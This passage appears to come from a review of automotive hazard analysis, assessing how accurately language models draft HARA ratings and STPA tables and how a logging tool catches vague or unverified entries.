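Car engineers can avoid part of the problem by using the ASIL where one exists. The ASIL's exposure class is also a likelihood, but of a driving situation rather than a software error. For findings without an ASIL, engineers could rank by severity first and use cost only to choose between remedies that work equally well.

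### Drafts by language models

Language models can produce hazard tables quickly, so a reviewer may receive one written by a model. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on a HARA for one malfunction, unrequested drive force. Each model received a driving situation and three worked examples, then had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, rate severity, exposure and controllability, and write a safety goal. The researchers compared the ratings with those of certified engineers on 1,000 test cases. Another language model scored the written answers, and its scores correlated well with engineers' scores on a sample of 180.

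The models were good at naming the people at risk, with several scoring above 0.95 out of 1, but did poorly on the ratings. Their best score for the ASIL was 0.261 on *macro-F1*, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A few fixed rules based on speed, weather and distance scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rules beat 13 of the 18 on controllability.

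Wu and colleagues also say that the models generally did well at describing hazardous events. This is hard to accept, because the best average score for the logic of the event was only 0.200 out of 1. In one case, a model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. In the engineers' version, the car was going downhill and the other vehicle was 33 metres away, and both details affect whether the driver can stop in time.

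The most dangerous error is rating a case QM when its true ASIL is A, B or C. The models made this error in 14.9 percent of such cases, and in 41.0 percent when asked to write out their reasoning first. Reviewers shouldn't treat a careful explanation as evidence for a QM rating. Models also gave ratings that were too high. For a person crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h, one model chose C3 and ASIL D, while the engineers chose C1 and ASIL B. These scores apply only to one malfunction and to models available by mid-2026. Later models may do better.

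Results for STPA look more favourable, partly because researchers measured different things. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their software on STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed the tasks with high accuracy. This accuracy shows how much of a draft is right, but a reviewer also needs to know what the draft leaves out.

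*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025) compares the unsafe control actions suggested by ChatGPT with lists made by people. When used once, ChatGPT suggested new ones but missed some that the people had found. Repeated prompting produced everything on the human lists and more. The best results came when a team of experts analyzed and organized each answer before continuing, but this also took the most time and skill.

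Tetteh and colleagues warn that a model may cite a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The tool running the model may also keep no record of which prompt produced which entry. Their tool logs every call to the model, checks the text for faults such as vague language and unverified standards, and blocks the final report until someone corrects the errors or gives a written reason for overriding them. In a test with 20 adversarial cases, adding their rules to the model's instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85.

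The tool also creates a table cell for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each cell or explain why the combination doesn't apply. But the model also proposes the controllers and commands. If it leaves out the driver, the tool creates no cells for the driver's commands, and the finished table doesn't show that anything is missing.
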